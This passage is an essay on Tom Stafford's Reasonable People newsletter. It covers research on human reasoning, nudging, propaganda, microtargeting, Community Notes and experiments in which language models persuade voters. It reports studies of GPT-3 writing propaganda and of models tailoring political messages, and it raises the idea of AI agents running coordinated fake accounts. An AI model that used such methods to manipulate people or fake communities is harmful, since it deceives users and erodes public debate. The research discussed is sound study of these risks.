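# Tom Stafford's Reasonable People newsletter: human reason, persuasion and language models

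## The newsletter's aims and its view of human reason

Reasonable People is an email newsletter in which the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford writes about psychological research on rationality, reason and persuasion. The University of Sheffield's *Professor Tom Stafford* page lists him as Professor of Cognitive Science. *Done*, his running log of his work, also lists a visiting professorship in computer science at Cambridge from February 2026, a BBC Future column from 2012 to 2017, and five years as Sheffield's Research Practice Lead, a job promoting robust research methods. That job probably helps explain why the newsletter so often discusses sample sizes and unpublished results.

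In *about tom*, the biography on his website, Stafford calls the newsletter a follow-up to his 2015 ebook *For argument's sake: evidence that reason can change minds*. The worry behind both appears in an essay from 2014. Stafford wrote that every week he heard of some new quirk of the mind, such as a finding that people holding a heavy clipboard judge public issues more important than people holding a light one. But democracy assumes that citizens can persuade each other with reasons, so if he believed the popular books on irrationality, he would have to choose between his profession and his politics. He went back to the classic persuasion experiments and concluded that "persuasion by reason alone can be a powerful force", as he puts it in *Books and projects*.

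Early issues are numbered. Issue 27, from 2022, has a main essay, a list of references, short notes on other people's work and a cartoon. Other issues are quick reviews of a single paper or report. Around the end of 2024, Reletter's directory page listed 57 issues and described the newsletter as weekly, although Stafford had posted nothing for four months before one issue that year. Everything is free to read, and subscribers who paid did so to support the writing. On 31 August 2026 Stafford announced in the newsletter that he had paused subscription payments, but he kept posting in September.

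### The middle ground

In issue 27, *Ideas matter*, Stafford says his motive for the newsletter is to articulate "the view of our psychology between being entirely biased and entirely rational". He distinguishes this view from three rival views.

One picture of human reason treats people as bundles of biases. Stafford places Robert Cialdini's bestseller *Influence* (1984) in this tradition because it reduces persuasion to six principles, such as scarcity ("sale ends Friday") and social proof (buying the suit everyone else wears). He accepts that these quirks exist but objects to writing as if there were nothing else. The opposite picture treats people as logicians and reasoning as whatever logic permits. A third holds that people are half biased and half rational. Stafford explicitly rejects this view too, though a hurried reader could mistake it for his own. He claims that "our biases have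 rationale", and that neither logic nor motivation alone accounts for reasoning.

When someone appears to make a mistake, Stafford thinks we should ask what they were trying to do and what information they had. The half-and-half picture leaves out that question because it assigns every mistake to the bad half. One apparent mistake is the gambler's fallacy, the expectation that a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails. Stafford points readers to the philosopher Kevin Dorst's argument that a rational actor would behave in just this way. Vaccine refusal is another example. *The smart unconscious*, a post on the Mind Hacks blog, which grew out of Stafford's first book, argues that no amount of information from doctors and officials will persuade people who doubt that those messengers have their interests at heart. It is sensible to discount a source you distrust, so any error lies in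 the distrust itself.

People can also reason better in groups than alone. In the Wason selection task, people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule of the form "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". About 90 percent get it wrong alone, but most get it right when they can discuss their reasoning in a group, according to *How to create better online environments* (2023), an episode of the podcast You Are Not So Smart about Stafford's attempts to apply this finding to online conversation. This is good evidence that testing people alone understates how well they can reason. It is weaker evidence about politics, because the card puzzle has a correct answer that one person can demonstrate to the others.

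Stafford adds a historical side to this middle ground, taken from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. MacIntyre holds that people always reason from inside a tradition, because there is no neutral place outside all traditions. They find the strongest objections to the tradition's current position, then restate the position so that it survives them. Stafford illustrates this with Jon Ronson's account of how the theologian Francis Schaeffer brought American evangelicals into the anti-abortion movement in the 1970s. Schaeffer's son suggested the topic, and the tour was failing until feminist protests rallied evangelicals to it. These events were accidents, but their effect depended on ideas and loyalties that the audience already had.

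### Nudging and framing

The same issue uses this view to distinguish nudging from framing, which critics often lump together. Nudging means arranging choices so that people tend to pick a particular option, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. Framing, in the linguist George Lakoff's account, means connecting a claim to values the audience already holds. "Tax relief", for example, presents tax as a burden, and everyone agrees that burdens should be lifted. The phrase works because American conservatives spent decades and a good deal of money promoting the ideas behind it through think tanks and talk radio. Stafford therefore thinks that framing takes people seriously as reasoning beings, while relying on nudges narrows a government's idea of how it can relate to the public.

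His favourite example is City of Sanctuary, a network that began locally in Sheffield and promotes hospitality to people fleeing violence. It could rebut myths about bogus asylum seekers one at a time, but each rebuttal would repeat the suspicion. Its name appeals instead to the duty of a host, as Stafford (2019) told a human rights meeting at Wilton Park, an agency of the UK Foreign Office.

The techniques are harder to separate than this suggests. Stafford says that "tax relief" smuggles in its metaphor, which works only if nobody notices, while a worker who learns about the pension default may heartily approve of it. The important difference seems to be whether the persuader could explain the method openly and still succeed. In the same issue, Stafford quotes a similar complaint from Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi that governments that use nudges often fail to explain why they set choices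 up as they do, or conceal it, and so have no way to learn from the public that they are wrong.

Stafford also discusses whether nudges work. He reports a 2022 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) in which Mertens and colleagues put the average effect at d = 0.45. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.45 means that the average nudged person scores higher than about 67 percent of people who weren't nudged, compared with 50 percent if nudges had no effect. As an example of a very large effect, Stafford cites one from the psychologist Ian Hussey, in which people's preference for chocolate over human faeces has a d of 4.52.

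Szaszi and colleagues replied that 0.45 is an average of published studies, which is too high if researchers publish mainly their successes. Mertens and colleagues had themselves reported signs of this bias. When Szaszi and colleagues corrected for it, their estimates were much closer to zero. Stafford checked the open data and found studies from the laboratory of Brian Wansink, who resigned after his university upheld accusations of scientific misconduct. He also cites a trial by Milkman and colleagues with 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Of 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise, only 8 percent produced a measurable change after they ended, and impartial judges could not predict which ones would.

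A few nudges could work well even if the average effect is near zero, and both camps agree that results vary a great deal. Still, the dispute weakens the idea that experts have reliable ways to influence the public. It doesn't directly support the other half of Stafford's view, that reasons move people, because people could be hard to persuade with arguments as well as hard to nudge.

### Does believing the public irrational make it so?

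At Wilton Park, Stafford began by apologising on behalf of psychologists, who he thinks have benefited from telling people they are irrational. He worried that campaigners who accept this message would conclude that only tricks persuade people, and would stop offering arguments. "By acting as if this is true we risk making it so," he said.

The more modest of the two claims is that a campaigner who believes people ignore arguments never tries them, and so never finds out that they would have worked. This is close to a point of logic. The bolder claim, that people who hear fewer reasons become worse at using them, needs two kinds of evidence. An experimenter could show some campaigners studies in which people ignored evidence, show others studies in which evidence changed minds, and count the reasons in the leaflets each group then wrote. Someone would then have to spend months following audiences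 who received each kind of leaflet, and test whether those who received the first group's leaflets had become worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

Stafford's own research measures the belief itself, a step that comes before either test. In *Quantifying belief in the rationality of others*, Stafford, Zhu and Dommett (2024) built a six-item "Faith in Reason" scale and gave it to a representative sample of 1,869 UK adults. On average, people leaned slightly towards agreeing with statements such as "The typical person is often irrational". Scores were related to general trust in others, but not to the sense that democracy is essential to a good society. The latter result is awkward for the view that contempt for other people's reasoning erodes support for democracy, though Stafford allows in *The effects of political disappointment* that the questions may have been too blunt to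 detect a link.

That post describes a second study, on the 2024 US presidential election. Stafford surveyed 501 people a week before the vote and 98 percent of them again a week after it. Democrats' faith in the reasonableness of others fell, while Republicans' hardly changed. It fell most among Democrats who had bet on their prediction by choosing a bonus that paid $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Self-reported confidence made no such difference.

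Stafford gives the size of the Democrats' fall as d = 0.77. The abstract of the later paper, *Belief in the reasonableness of others* (Stafford, 2026), gives the same figure for the gap between the two candidates' supporters after the election. These are different quantities, and since Republicans started slightly higher, part of the gap existed before anyone voted. A reader commenting on the post raised another problem, that loyal Democrats may have been repeating their party's explanation of the defeat. Even at face value, the result concerns what lowers faith in reason, not what low faith in reason does to public argument, so the bolder claim remains a conjecture.

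*The radical idea that people aren't stupid*, from the newsletter Experimental History, attributes the appeal of believing that others are stupid to naive realism, the assumption that one simply sees the world as it is. People who disagree then look mistaken, and they look stupid if they keep disagreeing. Stafford took up the subject in June 2026 in "Why we like to believe other people are stupid".

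### Changing minds and understanding opponents

Time is central to Stafford's account of belief change. Most experiments on communication deliver a message and measure its effect in the same sitting, and almost none invite participants back a month or a year later. In his Wilton Park remarks, Stafford argued that this favours influences that act at once, such as emotion and images, and misses the slower effects of good reasons and moral values. He returned to the theme in July 2026 with "Gradually, then all at once", subtitled "Why belief change is like bankruptcy", and with "Social thinking", on how other people, even imagined ones, can dispel "the illusion of understanding".

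Tone matters as well. Issue 27 quotes at length from an 1842 speech in which Abraham Lincoln told temperance campaigners to stop denouncing drinkers, because a man whom others despise and command "will retreat within himself". Stafford remarks that campaigners still routinely denounce people.

In one somewhat encouraging experiment, Stafford and Charlotte Brand gave vaccine-hesitant people in the UK information about COVID-19 vaccines, either through a scripted chatbot with branching replies or as static text. Attitudes improved equally in both groups, according to *The ideological Turing test*, notes by Stafford's friend Roberto on a talk Stafford gave in February 2026. The researchers concluded that engagement with the material mattered and the interface did not. Roberto cautions that the study measured attitudes, and people may feel better about a vaccine without getting it.

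Argument also requires each side to know what the other thinks. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "Ideological Turing Test", which a person passes by stating an opponent's view so well that opponents take it for their own. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) tested this by asking 600 people to write three reasons for their own side and three for the other, on Brexit, COVID-19 vaccines or veganism. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons on a seven-point scale without knowing who had written them, and each reason got ten ratings from each side. A reason written for the other side passed the main test if people on that side agreed with it, on average, at least as much as with the reasons their own side had written.

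| Writers, arguing for the other side | Passed relative to genuine reasons | Drew "agree" or "strongly agree" |
|---|---|---|
| Vegans | 71% | 32% |
| Non-vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Against vaccination | 54% | 54% |
| For vaccination | 54% | 49% |
| Leave voters | 64% | 46% |
| Remain voters | 66% | 44% |

The gap in the vegans' row arises because non-vegans, whom they were imitating, gave their own side's genuine reasons an average rating of only 4.49. Under the study's rules that rounds down to 4, "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan could pass by giving reasons that non-vegans felt neutral about.

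Before anyone rated the text, the researchers also changed "they" to "I" and deleted the many insults and sarcastic remarks. That was reasonable if the aim was to test knowledge of the arguments, but some people who passed had first written something their opponents would have found insulting. Brand and colleagues leave open whether the pass rates show surprising success or surprising failure. Success seems more likely, partly because in a separate American study, *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test*, supporters of each party wrote convincing 100-word statements as members of the other.

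People who understood their opponents were more likely to think well of them, though the link is probably small. On Brexit, 41 percent of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, against 38 percent of those who failed. On veganism, the share rejecting the idea that opponents were immoral rose from 44 percent among those who failed to 70 percent among those who passed under the stricter test, but only from 56 to 58 percent under the relative one. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who said they often read about the topic, or often discussed it with opponents, did no better at the task.

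### The case from bias research

Critics of the middle ground can cite an experiment that Stafford himself describes. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a newspaper story about crime in a town, which called crime a beast for half of them and a virus for the other half. Readers of the beast version gave more support to policing and prison, while readers of the virus version gave more support to education and economic repair. A metaphor is not a reason to prefer prisons, and few readers would cite one to defend their choice. If such a small cue can shift opinions on policy, people may come up with their reasons afterwards. The philosopher John Gray, whom Stafford quotes in the 2014 essay, takes this view and calls our acts "end points in long sequences of unconscious responses".

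Stafford answers that an experiment of this kind shows only what differs between its groups. Suppose 60 in every 100 people who read the beast version wanted more police, compared with 50 in every 100 who read the virus version. The metaphor would account for ten people in every 100, but the experiment would not explain why fifty wanted more police under either version, or why forty wanted more under neither. Psychologists seldom discuss the ten alongside the other ninety, and Stafford calls the result "a very dangerous half truth about human reasoning". Some of the effects may also depend on artificial questions since, as Experimental History notes, certain cognitive illusions disappear when researchers pose the problem in everyday terms.

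This is right as a point about inference, since "a metaphor moved some people" does not imply "people do not reason". But it does not establish what moved the ninety, which may have been reasons, upbringing or loyalty to a party. The appeal to slow effects has the same gap, because if almost nobody runs long studies, almost nobody has measured the lasting power of good arguments either. The claim that biases have a rationale also risks explaining too much, because an ingenious psychologist can find a rationale for nearly any mistake after the event. The claim is informative only where it predicts which errors will fade, for instance when people talk a problem through or hear from a source they trust, and the Wason result meets that standard.

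The most troublesome evidence comes from the political scientist Brendan Nyhan. Mind Hacks reports his finding that many parents opposed to vaccination will drop a mistaken belief when they see the correction, yet become more determined not to vaccinate. A defender of the middle ground can reply that the parents' main reason was distrust of doctors, not the mistaken belief. That is plausible, and a study could test it by trying to reduce the distrust first and then measuring whether parents become more willing to vaccinate.

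## Propaganda, targeted advertising and trust in public debate

Stafford thinks propaganda seldom changes what people believe, though most warnings about it assume that it works that way, and in several issues of the newsletter he questions studies that suggest it does. He still considers propaganda dangerous. A democracy needs politicians who expect voters to notice lies, and voters who share enough facts to argue with each other, and propaganda could damage both without changing anyone's vote. The case that it erodes trust rests mostly on argument, whereas experiments can measure changes in belief.

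### Propaganda written by GPT-3

In December 2021 a team from Georgetown and Stanford tested whether GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, could write foreign propaganda. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The team started with six real articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. For each topic, the team gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style, and had it write three new articles.

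Each of the 8,221 American adults in the study rated the main claims on four topics without reading anything about them, and these ratings served as the control. They then read one article on each of the other two topics and rated the main claims on those topics.

| What people had read on the topic | Agreed or strongly agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
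| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that failed to make the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from prompts in better English | 46.4% |
| The best of three from those prompts on each topic | 52.7% |

Stafford reviewed the study in issue 51, which has the same title as the paper. He gave the study a "gold star" for rigour because the team registered its analysis plan in advance and shared its data. He is 90 percent sure he would get the same result if he repeated it, but he has doubts about what the result means.

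Stafford dismisses the last row of the table because testing several articles and discarding the weaker ones must raise the average. Chance alone would produce some of the gain. If three articles were equally persuasive and their scores differed only through sampling error, the top score would average about 0.85 standard errors too high. He goes a little far in calling the comparison meaningless, since propagandists can also discard their weaker articles, as Goldstein and colleagues point out. But a fair test would pick the best articles using half the respondents, measure them on the other half, and allow the human propagandists three attempts as well.

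Stafford also thinks agreement on a five-point scale is a shallow measure. People paid to click through a survey may say they agree with a claim without being willing to bet on it or change their vote. The control group read nothing, so the higher agreement among those who read an article may partly reflect people repeating what they had just read. Stafford considers that a reasonable response from someone with no stake in the question, and few Americans can have had firm views on Saudi funding for the wall. A second survey a month later would show whether the agreement lasted. But the researchers told participants at the end that the articles were propaganda, and delaying that until after a second survey would have left thousands of people misinformed in the meantime.

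These last objections apply equally to the human-written and machine-written articles, so they don't affect the comparison. GPT-3 wrote propaganda about as well as the propagandists did. How much that matters depends on whether the propagandists were achieving anything, and on whether a shortage of text was holding them back, which Stafford doubts.

GPT-4 had overtaken GPT-3 by the time the paper came out, and in June 2026 Stafford reviewed a "compelling new report" that AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans. *Generative propaganda* found that AI tools increased the number and range of articles on a state-backed disinformation website. In issue 51, Stafford bet that the harm would come mainly from "false identities, communities and narratives", and much less from persuasive text.

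### Does propaganda persuade anyone?

Stafford's scepticism draws on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that historians of propaganda mistake its other effects for persuasion. Propaganda can encourage people to say aloud what they already believe, and help them coordinate with others who agree. Citizens can also learn from it which beliefs their government finds acceptable. In Stafford's summary, once Mercier sets these effects aside, he finds no good evidence that propaganda has ever persuaded anyone.

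In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, Mercier argues that evolution made people wary of being misled, so they reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or offers a good argument. In strategy+business' *The evolution of trust*, he calls even Nazi and Stalinist propaganda "surprisingly ineffective at changing people's minds". *From Panic to Policy* (2024) reports that the American military spent hundreds of millions of dollars on propaganda in Afghanistan and elsewhere, with mixed success.

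Readers of the online magazine Persuasion put an obvious counterexample to Mercier. In 2002 the New York Times and others reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and most of the public believed it. Mercier replied that believing it was rational, since people already had grounds to suspect Saddam Hussein, many were glad of a reason for war, and the newspaper is usually accurate. This is a fair defence of the public's reasoning, but it also implies that a falsehood can spread widely through a source people trust, so a propagandist who can pass for a trusted source can overcome their wariness. Stafford's worry about false identities is therefore more serious than his relaxed view of persuasive text might suggest.

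Stafford called the next issue "Propaganda is dangerous, but not because it is persuasive", and said in its subtitle that he would "pick at the claim that propaganda 'doesn't work'". He therefore accepts most of what Mercier says about persuasion, but doesn't conclude that propaganda is harmless. Another of the magazine's readers gave a good example, the Russian government's account of its war in Ukraine. It may convert few Russians, but it shows them the approved story and prompts them to repeat it in public, so the government gets their support without needing much of their approval.

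### Microtargeting

Many people fear that microtargeting lets campaigns infer voters' personalities from what they do online and exploit their weaknesses. Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, advertised this ability, though it probably exaggerated a good deal. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, argue that generative AI could now make microtargeting a cheap and "highly scalable 'manipulation machine'".

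They tested one personality trait, openness to experience, which runs from a preference for the familiar to an appetite for the new. A language model scored political adverts for their appeal to open people. British participants then rated ten adverts each for persuasiveness, on a scale from 1 to 5, and filled in a personality questionnaire. For each person *i* and advert *j*, the researchers calculated

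mismatch = |z(openness of person *i*) − z(openness of advert *j*)|

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below average. In two studies using real Facebook adverts, with 440 and 804 participants, each extra unit of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 and 0.08 points.

They then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite adverts for people high or low in openness. One advert calling for universal access to vaccines invited readers to "experience the extraordinary" in one version and to "take the traditional approach" in the other. Each unit of mismatch now lowered an advert's score by only 0.01 points for GPT-3's adverts, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.03 points for ChatGPT's.

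That drop deserves more attention than Simchon and colleagues give it. Real adverts differ in subject as well as style, so one about climate change might suit open people because of its topic. The rewritten adverts came in pairs on the same subject, and each participant saw one of the pair at random. This tests tailoring more cleanly, and the effect was less than half as large, though these early models may have tailored the adverts badly.

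After a reader asked him about the paper, Stafford replotted its data in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*. Ratings varied hugely from person to person and less from advert to advert, but even the differences between adverts were far larger than the effect of personalisation. He accepts that personalisation may have some effect, but thinks it is too small for personalised advertising to count as a manipulation machine.

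The differences between people matter less to a campaign than they appear to in the plot, because it can't do much about voters who rate every advert poorly, but it can use the differences between adverts. Stafford advises campaigners to look for messages that persuade everyone before fine-tuning for small groups.

But finding those messages is hard. Stafford reports that the political scientist David Broockman and colleagues asked political practitioners to predict which campaign messages would persuade the public. They did no better than ordinary people and didn't agree with each other. The usual categories, such as whether an advert is positive or negative, don't predict success. Stafford suspects that campaign staff, who tend to be younger, more progressive and more political than swing voters, assume that whatever persuades them will persuade everyone else. If he is right, campaigns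 need to test messages on voters, and a propagandist who relied on their own judgment to pick the best of GPT-3's articles would probably choose badly.

Lewandowsky and his co-authors reply that small effects add up. They simulated 100,000 responses and estimated that moving people from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people. In slides for a talk, *The Microtargeting Manipulation Machine*, Lewandowsky points out that a correlation of about 0.1, which sounds negligible, is about the size of the effect of antihistamines on a runny nose. Bernard (2024) notes in *Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI* that a few thousand votes in a swing state can decide an American presidential election.

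A small effect on votes could matter, but the simulation relies on ratings of adverts. It counts people as persuaded when their rating crosses the midpoint of the scale, and the ratings include items such as "Overall, I like this ad". Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, defend the measure by citing a study in which anti-vaping adverts that people rated as more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. This is some reason to trust ratings as a guide to which adverts work, but it doesn't show how many votes a rating point is worth. The argument from scale also supports Stafford's position, because if the small gain from tailoring matters across millions of voters, the larger gain from choosing a better advert matters more.

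Experiments that measure attitudes directly mostly favour him. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 tailor messages to each participant's demographic details. The tailored messages persuaded people, but not detectably more than generic ones did. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that AI messages shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no evidence that customised messages beat a single generic one. Neither result rules out an advantage. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts stress that they tried only one model and one way of prompting it. A review of 702 experimental tests also supports Simchon and colleagues. It found that messages matched to their audience did better, with an average correlation of 0.17. Tailoring probably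 helps somewhat, but so far the choice of message seems to matter more.

Carrella and colleagues also tested whether a warning could protect people from targeted adverts. In three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 participants, a pop-up told people that an advert appeared to be written in a style tailored to them. The warning made no meaningful difference, and targeted adverts kept their advantage. The researchers find this worrying because laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on transparency. Yet if an honest technique is one that still works after the persuader has explained it, the same result makes tailored style look less like manipulation. It is hard to choose between these readings without knowing how many participants took the pop-up seriously.

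Several of Lewandowsky's objections to microtargeting apply whether or not it persuades people. Few people consent to this use of their data. A party can make incompatible promises to different groups of voters, and its opponents can't rebut a promise they never see. Stafford titled issue 22 "Microtargeting is not mind control" and wrote in its subtitle that exaggerated beliefs about these adverts "obscure real risks".

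### The load-bearing myth

Stafford's fullest account of such risks is issue 14, *The load-bearing myths of democracy*, which discusses a 2019 essay by David Karpf, a scholar of political communication. Karpf's argument has five steps:

1. The public has always been more or less misinformed about politics.
2. Politicians have nevertheless tended to act as though voters were watching and would punish betrayal. Partly they feared getting caught, and partly they felt obliged to honour voters' trust.
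3. This belief in an attentive public prevents some of the worst abuses of power, even if it is partly a myth. In Karpf's phrase, it is "load-bearing".
4. Rampant disinformation undermines the myth. Politicians who think the public consists of easily duped partisans see no need to take difficult votes, and those who think nobody follows policy have no reason to put the public good above their party's short-term gain.
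5. Disinformation can therefore damage democracy even if it changes no votes.

Karpf adds that journalists and researchers make things worse when they exaggerate how well Russian trolls manipulated voters in 2016, because they too are telling politicians that the public is gullible.

The fourth step needs the most support. Karpf says researchers agree almost unanimously that these indirect trends are "toxic and abundant", but politicians could have become less honest for other reasons, such as safe seats or voters who would never desert their party. To show that disinformation is to blame, researchers would need to find that politicians came to think voters were paying less attention as disinformation spread, and that the politicians who lowered their estimates most became less honest.

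The argument also has the uncomfortable implication that, if the myth is useful but false, political scientists do harm by publishing evidence of voters' ignorance. Stafford responds by asking how to make the myth truer. He compares politics with shopping, where a few obsessive bargain hunters notice that "3 for £2" is a con when a single item costs 65p, and tell everyone they know. Shops then have to be honest even with customers who never check. Stafford admits that politics differs from a market, and that nobody knows how many attentive citizens it would take to have the same effect.

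One of Stafford's two additions to Karpf's argument is that personalised news and political messages erode the common ground that debate requires. Two people can't agree on a response to coronavirus if one of them thinks it doesn't exist. He argues that political advertising could wreck public deliberation in this way even if its effect on votes were almost impossible to detect. This is hard to reconcile with his view that such messages rarely change beliefs, because people who see different adverts and ignore them have as much in common as before. The argument is stronger when it concerns what has been said in public, because nobody else can challenge a promise that only its recipients see, however few of them believe it.

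Karpf argues that politicians come to feel less bound by their obligations to the public. Stafford also adds that politicians who think voters are fickle or stupid stop trying to find out what voters want, and so no longer learn what those obligations are. He expressed the same fear about campaigners at Wilton Park, who have less power than politicians, and neither claim has been tested.

### Social media and Community Notes

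Stafford is more willing to blame social media than persuasive text. In *Another algorithm is possible* (June 2026), he writes that one of the more plausible charges against social media is that it changes how we see other people, especially political opponents. Social scientists use the term "affective polarisation" for the feeling that people who disagree with you are hateful as well as wrong.

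The mechanism Stafford proposes involves engagement algorithms, which fill a user's feed with whatever they are likely to click on, comment on or linger over. *The better algorithms of our nature* explains that such an algorithm can treat furious and enthusiastic replies much the same, so replies from both supporters and opponents count in an extreme post's favour. He cites a study which found that anger in posts about American policy rose between 2013 and 2025, even among the same users. Stafford thinks Twitter may have contributed by making its algorithmic feed the default in March 2016, but the timing is weak evidence because Trump also won the presidency that year.

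Better evidence comes from an experiment by Jonathan Stray and colleagues. Nearly 10,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that could alter their feeds on Facebook, X or Reddit for several months in 2024. A control group kept the standard algorithm, and each of the others got one of five alternatives. Adding relevant news from ideologically diverse sources reduced affective polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations. Promoting posts that both parties endorsed, while demoting toxic ones, reduced it by 0.042. The researchers equate the effect with undoing about two and a half years of the rise in American polarisation. With the new feeds, people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X, and Stray says the researchers don't know why.

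All five alternatives reduced polarisation, though only two did so significantly. Stafford finds this striking and infers that the platforms polarise people by default. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because all five groups were compared with the same control group. If the control group's members happened to be unusually hostile, every alternative would appear to reduce polarisation.

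His enthusiasm is also hard to reconcile with his dismissal of a small microtargeting effect as unimportant. Dommett and Stafford had also argued in *The truth about digital propaganda* (2024) that feed algorithms have minimal effects on polarisation. He could answer that Stray's team measured feelings about real opponents over months, while Simchon and colleagues measured immediate reactions to adverts. That is a good reason to trust Stray's result more, but 0.04 standard deviations is still a small effect, and he needs Lewandowsky's argument from scale to show that it matters.

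The feed that promoted posts with support from both parties used a bridging algorithm. X uses another for Community Notes, where volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. The algorithm predicts each person's ratings from their past ones, then discounts the support that political leaning explains. Suppose 1,000 left-wing users and ten right-wing users approve of one note, while 50 from each side approve of another. A simple count would favour the first note, but a bridging algorithm would favour the second. One side therefore gains little by organising its members to vote together.

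Because notes must win support across groups, many never appear. In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) found that on 91 percent of posts with proposed notes, no note won enough support to be shown. The system also depends on volunteers continuing to take part. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) examined the volunteers' motives and looked for signs of instability among them.

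Community notes can also be manipulated, and blocking a note is probably easier than promoting one, since most notes fail anyway. Stafford describes an investigation by the publication Indicator into five accounts that seem to have worked together to keep notes off posts by Britain's Conservative Party. Two were active only during the 2024 election, and he thinks a handful of activists, or even one person, could have run all five. He wonders what now stops professionals from using AI agents to run thousands of such accounts. *Community Notes*, by Meta's Oversight Board, raises a similar concern about coordinated disinformation networks. Such an operation would need fake volunteers from both political sides who appeared to agree, much like the false communities Stafford predicted in issue 51.

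## Whether persuasive language models are good news

Stafford sees little to fear in a propaganda article or a tailored advert. He finds conversations with language models a harder case, because large experiments show that they change people's minds. Two of these experiments were published in the same week of December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, and Stafford reviewed both in *Language models are persuasive and that's a good thing*.

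Stafford begins by noting that the models persuaded people mainly by offering facts and arguments, as people do with each other. This works only while people trust a model, and he expects them to trust it less if it proves unreliable. Anyone it does persuade will also hear the other side, especially during an election, and whatever led them to their original view will still be there. Conversation, the press, fact-checkers and events preserve some common ground about what is true, which limits what persuaders can reasonably claim. The case that fits the facts therefore has an advantage, though a false one may win for a while.

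Stafford thinks persuasive language models continue the history of persuasive books. He asks readers to imagine the same alarm about books. Books persuade because they contain facts and arguments, so a book full of lies could presumably persuade anyone of anything. People have been able to write such books for thousands of years. He doesn't say they were harmless, and he mentions the religious wars of the 17th century.

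This is a good reply to anyone who thinks models have an uncanny power over us, but it is less helpful for explaining how lies get caught. Everyone who buys a book gets the same text, so a critic can read it and publish a rebuttal, while a chatbot argues in private and words its case differently each time. A company can also update its model overnight, whereas a publisher can't revise every copy of a book that quickly.

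### The two studies

Both teams asked people to rate a candidate or policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. Suppose one group starts at an average of 50 and finishes at 62 after a model argues for a policy. A control group, which has no such conversation, also starts at 50 but finishes at 52. The treatment effect is 62 − 52 = 10 points, although the first group moved by 12. Everyone could have moved a little, or a few people a long way, so the effect doesn't show that one person in ten changed sides.

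Stafford originally wrote that the researchers had measured the change in ratings from before to after. A reader questioned this, and Ben Tappin, who worked on the *Science* study, explained that his team compared the two groups' later ratings and used the earlier ones only to make the estimate more precise. Stafford published a correction, which does not affect his argument.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* study, covered the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each chatbot backed one of two candidates, in the American case Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and was instructed to be "positive, respectful and fact-based" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes,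 according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Brewminate reports an average shift of ten points in Canada and Poland, and a shift of 10 to 14 points in a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics.

Lin's team classified what the chatbots had said and found that politeness and evidence were the most common strategies. Stafford admits this is not very surprising, since the researchers had told the chatbots to use both.

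The *Science* study gives him stronger support because it compared strategies. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from UK adults who talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. "Be as persuasive as you can" produced an effect of 8.3 points, while an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6, or 27 percent more. They also found that post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a huge body of text, made models up to 51 percent more persuasive.

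| Change to the model or its instructions | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Picking the best of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the best draft by predicting how far each one would shift the listener's opinion. The small gain from personal information fits Stafford's view of microtargeted adverts.

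Two techniques that psychologists recommend did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive: deep canvassing, which relies on patient listening and personal stories, and moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values. Stafford welcomes this as a defeat for psychology's "grab-bag of persuasive tricks", but moral reframing is close to the framing he praised in City of Sanctuary. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may use these techniques better than language models do.

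### Conversation, text and speed

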